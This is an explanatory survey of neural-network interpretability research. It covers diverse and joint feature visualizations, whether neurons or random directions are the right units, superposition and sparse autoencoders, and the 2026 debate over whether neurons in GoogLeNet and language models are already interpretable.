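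They also rewarded a larger minimum distance between images rather than a larger average distance, because a high average can hide near-duplicates. Suppose a neuron responds to stripes of a certain width regardless of their position, so the possible images form a circle of phases. Two images at 0° and two at 180° have an average distance of 120° over the six pairs. Four images spaced 90° apart have the same average but cover the circle much better. The minimum distance is 0° in the first arrangement and 90° in the second. The 2017 diversity term sums over all pairs, so it may also leave some images nearly alike.

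In one fairly early layer of the network VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues increased the smallest distance by a factor of 2 to 100 while keeping at least 90% of the activation. Random restarts had missed most of this variety. A copy of the network with random weights allowed much less variety, which suggests that most of it comes from training.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) later tried the idea on living neurons in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They fitted a network to predict how individual neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to photographs. For each neuron, they then made 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at 85% or more of the predicted response to the best image. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons' responses averaged 75% of their response to the best image.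 They tested 500 neurons, picked from those with highly varied images.

Ding and colleagues also searched more than 41 million crops of natural images for equally strong predicted responses. Only 0.006% qualified, and only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such crops. These crops looked much like the optimized images but were less varied. For neurons this selective, optimization therefore produced more variety than the search did, although *Feature Visualization* treats variety as the great advantage of photographs.

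### Adding two neurons

Even varied images of one neuron leave out the other neurons that respond at the same time. The simplest joint image maximizes the sum of two channels' activations. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gives a black-and-white mosaic. If both channels are in the same layer, maximizing the sum amounts to optimizing along the direction that weights them equally.

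A large sum doesn't require both channels to respond, however. One example in the published code combines a channel labeled "art" with one labeled "large fluffy". Optimized separately for 512 steps, they reach 1,147 and 791. Optimized together, their sum reaches 1,273, about two thirds of the 1,938 they would reach without interference. The "art" channel alone could account for most of the 1,273.

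Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, used an objective that also rewards the right balance between the two:

(y · h) × cos(y, h)⁴

Here y is the pair of activations, h is a vector of length 1 that sets the desired mixture, and cos(y, h) measures how closely y matches that mixture. For an equal mixture, h is (0.71, 0.71). A plain sum is higher for activations of (10, 0) than for (4, 5), since 10 is more than 9. The new objective gives (10, 0) a score of 1.8 and (4, 5) a score of 6.2.

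They tried 60 mixtures for each of several pairs of GoogLeNet neurons, including mixtures with negative values, which the network would later set to zero. In one pair, the neurons responded to stripes in opposite orientations. These two rarely responded together to photographs, and it was very difficult to optimize an image that made them do so. Other pairs with opposing responses to photographs did not have this difficulty. Two pairs had uncorrelated responses to photographs. The neurons in one traded off against each other almost exactly, while those in the other could respond together with little loss.

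So joint optimization can show which combinations are possible, and photographs alone would not have distinguished these cases. A failed optimization is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search might have missed a suitable image. Hamblin and colleagues ran each search from five different starts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Interpolating between two neurons

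Instead of one joint image, a researcher can make a series in which the objective shifts gradually from one neuron to the other:

(1 − t) · activation of neuron 1 + t · activation of neuron 2

With five images, t takes the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows such a series that goes from a neuron that seems to detect artistic patterns to one that seems to detect lizard eyes.

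Each image starts from its own random noise, so an eye may appear in a different corner every time, and these changes of layout hide the smaller changes due to the objective. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah explain how they line the images up. They build each image as

image i = σ(unique part i + shared part)

where σ squeezes the values into the range allowed for colors. The shared part usually has a lower resolution and serves as a common reference for the layout.

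An example with two numbers, x and y, shows the effect of a shared component. When an optimizer adjusts them separately to minimize (x² − 1)² and (y² − 1)², each ends at either 1 or −1, and from independent random starts they end at the same value half the time. If x and y contain a shared component, changing it moves both in the same direction, which makes matching results more likely, although the objective and its solutions stay the same.

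The article also adds an alignment term, which, unlike sharing, changes the objective. It penalizes differences between the activations that neighboring images produce in a lower layer. According to Lucent's documentation, sharing works so well by itself that the term may be obsolete. Both techniques make the series smoother, so a gradual change from a swirl to an eye is not evidence that the network treats the two as similar.

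Joint images show what kinds of picture activate two neurons together, but they don't show how the network combines the two responses. A black-and-white mosaic can activate both neurons it was optimized for even if no later neuron uses that combination. Checking whether one does would require examining the weights from the two neurons to later layers.

Joint images of two neurons also show only a small part of how neurons interact. The 512 channels of mixed4a alone make 130,816 possible pairs, and a photograph can activate many channels at once. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that interpolation shows how a few directions interact, while "in reality there are hundreds of directions interacting."

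## Whether the neuron is the right unit: random directions and superposition

The neuron whose diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars is mixed4e, unit 55. The ball neuron's images also look varied, but they share an obvious idea. Olah and colleagues could find no such idea linking two kinds of animal face and the body of a car, and concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. If neurons are only the axes of activation space, they may not be special, so Olah and colleagues asked whether these basis directions should be any more interpretable than other directions.

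### Neurons and random directions

Christian Szegedy, who later led the design of GoogLeNet, had raised the same question with another team in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They collected the images that most activated individual neurons and the images whose activations measured highest along random directions. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, and the random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons.

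Bau, Zhou and colleagues got a different answer in *Network Dissection* (2017), where they counted matches between units and concepts instead of relying on impressions. They used images in which people had marked where various concepts appear. A unit matched a concept if the area where it responded strongly overlapped enough with the marked area. They then gradually rotated the 256 units of one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, toward a random orientation. Rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of units but loses no information, because it can be reversed. The further they rotated, the fewer units matched a concept.

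The two results are compatible. People are good at finding a theme in a handful of pictures, so a random direction can look meaningful without matching any concept on a fixed list. A random direction may also look meaningful because of a single neuron. If it gives a large weight to a neuron for dog faces, the photographs that activate that neuron most strongly may rank highest along the direction, whatever the other weights are.

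Olah and colleagues said their experience broadly matched both papers, in that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. They gave no count, and they hand-picked the random directions in their illustration for interpretability, so it shows that such directions exist but not how common they are.

A mathematical reason to expect neurons to have some advantage is that GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, and the result of this step depends on the axes. If a layer only multiplied and added, one could rotate its neurons by any angle, build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights, and get exactly the same output. Little would then lead training to favor one set of axes over another.

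If two neurons have values 1 and −1, setting negative values to zero gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which has no negative value to remove, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the axes, and researchers call axes that matter in this way a privileged basis. The cutoff at zero can suppress weak evidence for a feature that lies along a neuron's axis, but it can't do this as cleanly for a feature spread over several neurons. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but one neuron could still respond to both cats and cars.

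### From mixed neurons to superposition

In 2017 Olah and colleagues had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and they weren't sure that particularly meaningful ones existed. Their Lucid library could make an image for any direction the user supplied. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Schubert, Mordvintsev and four others took directions from photographs. At each position of a photograph, they treated the activations of all the channels as one vector and made an image for it. They also used matrix factorization to sort neurons into a few groups that were active together. These directions were specific to each photograph, so they didn't provide a general list of what a layer detects.

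Olah then returned largely to single neurons. *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Nick Cammarata, Schubert and three others, opened a series of Distill articles on circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. It defined features as directions, though most of its examples, such as curve detectors, were neurons. Unit 55 reappeared as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The team rejected the idea that it was detecting some subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because the optimized images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They also described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mostly detected dogs, and they called this superposition.

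Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the reading along its direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is cos 120°, or −0.5. The network can set the negative readings to zero, which makes all three correct. When the first two features are both present with strength 1, the reading for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength.

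The arrangement therefore works only if features seldom occur together, which is likely when each is sparse, or rarely present. Researchers at Anthropic and Harvard showed this in 2022 with toy networks that had fewer dimensions than features. The networks stored only the most important features when features were common, but when features were sparse they stored more of them than they had dimensions, with some interference between them.

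*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. For example, two features could lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though there would be no more features than neurons and the features wouldn't interfere with each other.

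The usual tool for finding overlapping directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It computes

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where x is the list of activations, f is a longer list of features, W, b and c are learned, and g traditionally sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild x from f while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f has its own direction in activation space, so training supplies the directions that Olah and colleagues didn't know how to choose.

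Most of this work has been on language models, but *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to GoogLeNet. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors and split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features.

The 2017 article had two ingredients of this theory. It treated directions and neurons equally as candidate units, and it showed a neuron that seemed to mix concepts. It didn't propose that a layer might represent more features than it has neurons, and it didn't offer a method for finding the directions. It also didn't discuss sparsity, which explains how overlapping features can remain readable.

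### Unit 55 and GoogLeNet in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the evidence from *Zoom In*. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that the field misread its best-known examples, including the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay by 雷峰网 (Leiphone), identifies that neuron as 4e:55, which is unit 55 in the 2017 article.

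According to this report, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, also describes the cats and cars as sharing a V shape.

The flames and jets of water are the most informative examples because they are neither animals nor cars. The spoon was informative about the fur neuron in the same way. The inhibition by round shapes is also useful evidence, but a search for strong activations would miss it. GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero, so the inhibition is visible only in the neuron's value before that step.

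On this account, feature visualization caused part of the error. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that optimization tends to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team adjusted the regularization so that the optimized images activated the network more like real photographs do. Olah and colleagues had warned in 2017 that their diversity term could add unrelated eyes, yet three years later *Zoom In* used eyes and whiskers to rule out a shared feature.

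Still, the V-shaped examples were hand-picked, as were the cats and cars. Testing the neuron on plain drawings of Vs and circles would be stricter, especially if combined with a measurement of how much of its response to ordinary photographs the shape can explain.

Cammarata also reinterprets the car detector that seemed to be spread across dog neurons. 雷峰网 reports that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, which can be true of a car or a dog. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah thought the network stored the car in this combination of neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If that is right, the original evidence for superposition in GoogLeNet was very weak, although the 2022 experiments with toy networks don't depend on it.

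Cammarata's broader evidence comes from retraining. Cammarata and colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer. When Cammarata added architectural improvements developed after GoogLeNet, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The improved networks remained broadly interpretable over a 300-fold range of sizes. But the original architecture's deep layers were still messy after retraining, so readers of the 2017 article still have good reason to be careful with GoogLeNet's deeper neurons.

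In another experiment, Cammarata cut the 480 neurons of layer 3b down to ten and retrained the network. 雷峰网 reports that the ten neurons covered broader categories without mixing unrelated ones. For instance, a single neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. 雷峰网 presents this as a refutation of superposition, but the test is weak because curves are common in photographs and often occur together, whereas superposition appeared in the toy networks only when features were sparse. Shrinking a late layer in the same way would test the hypothesis better, since features there, such as particular breeds of dog, are rare.

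The evidence from sparse autoencoders is also mixed. 雷峰网 reports that the extracted features in Cammarata's tests responded to a range several times broader than the original neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the cleaner features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, unless the two used very different layers or measures.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from its old ones during training. One example in 雷峰网 is a neuron that first responded to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers. Its responses then spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Each step makes sense, but many people would still call the resulting neuron polysemantic.

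The disagreement is partly about what "unrelated" means. Knowing that a neuron's history is coherent does little to help a researcher identify what is in a photograph, but it matters more to one studying how the network works. Under superposition, the things that share a neuron could be an arbitrary set, whereas a history of small steps is something the researcher can trace.

### The dispute over language models

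Most of the argument since October has been about language models. Their neurons respond to text and are in parts of the network called MLP layers. In many current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so researchers often study the two cases separately. Results for these neurons don't automatically apply to GoogLeNet.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

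MIT Technology Review, as summarized in *Media Monitor*, reported three critical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

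Potts's objection was fair to an essay presented as informal and as a working hypothesis. Hilton's separate objection is that even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, researchers could still know almost nothing about what the neurons do together.

More systematic evidence came in November from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The group, which includes Cammarata, studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and used random directions as a baseline, as Szegedy's team had done in 2013. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialized sub-networks on each pass, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than their others. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However,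 the comparison passages were random text, which is much easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They also find that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes of their range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise there. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Neurons were polysemantic over a broad range of activations, but their top activations could be as clean as the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The neurons did worse at detecting very specific things, such as particular pairs of words. If the same held for image classifiers, it would partly justify a method based only on the extremes.

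*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests how general the sparsity result is by allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models and measuring how many neurons each has to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept per word or word fragment rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore use a smaller fraction of their neurons at a time, but explaining a given prediction means examining more of them.

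Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship program, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still fire for unrelated reasons. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A description of its inputs would make it look polysemantic, even though it promotes the same word each time. Feature visualization covers only inputs, so it would miss this shared output.

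Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, came close to testing the argument about privileged axes. They looked for the smallest circuit that makes a language model prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They described the MLP layers' part of the circuit using either the neurons' activations, taken right after the function applied to each neuron separately, or the layers' outputs, which are linear mixtures of those activations. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. With a better method for scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behavior almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders. The simple grammatical task may favor small circuits, but the comparison supports the view that the axes where the function acts are special.

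Clean neurons also don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs more compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. GoogLeNet has no residual stream, so this argument can't reconcile the two sides for unit 55.

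Hewitt (2026) criticizes directions as well, in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behavior. If a direction stands for one feature, making the vector longer should only make that feature stronger. Hewitt found a single vector that steered a model toward a different task at each of four lengths. Two other vectors each worked well for their own task, but their sum steered the model toward an unrelated one. These results show that even a well-chosen direction may not have one fixed meaning. They don't show how often a model's own features behave this way, because Hewitt trained the vectors to do so.
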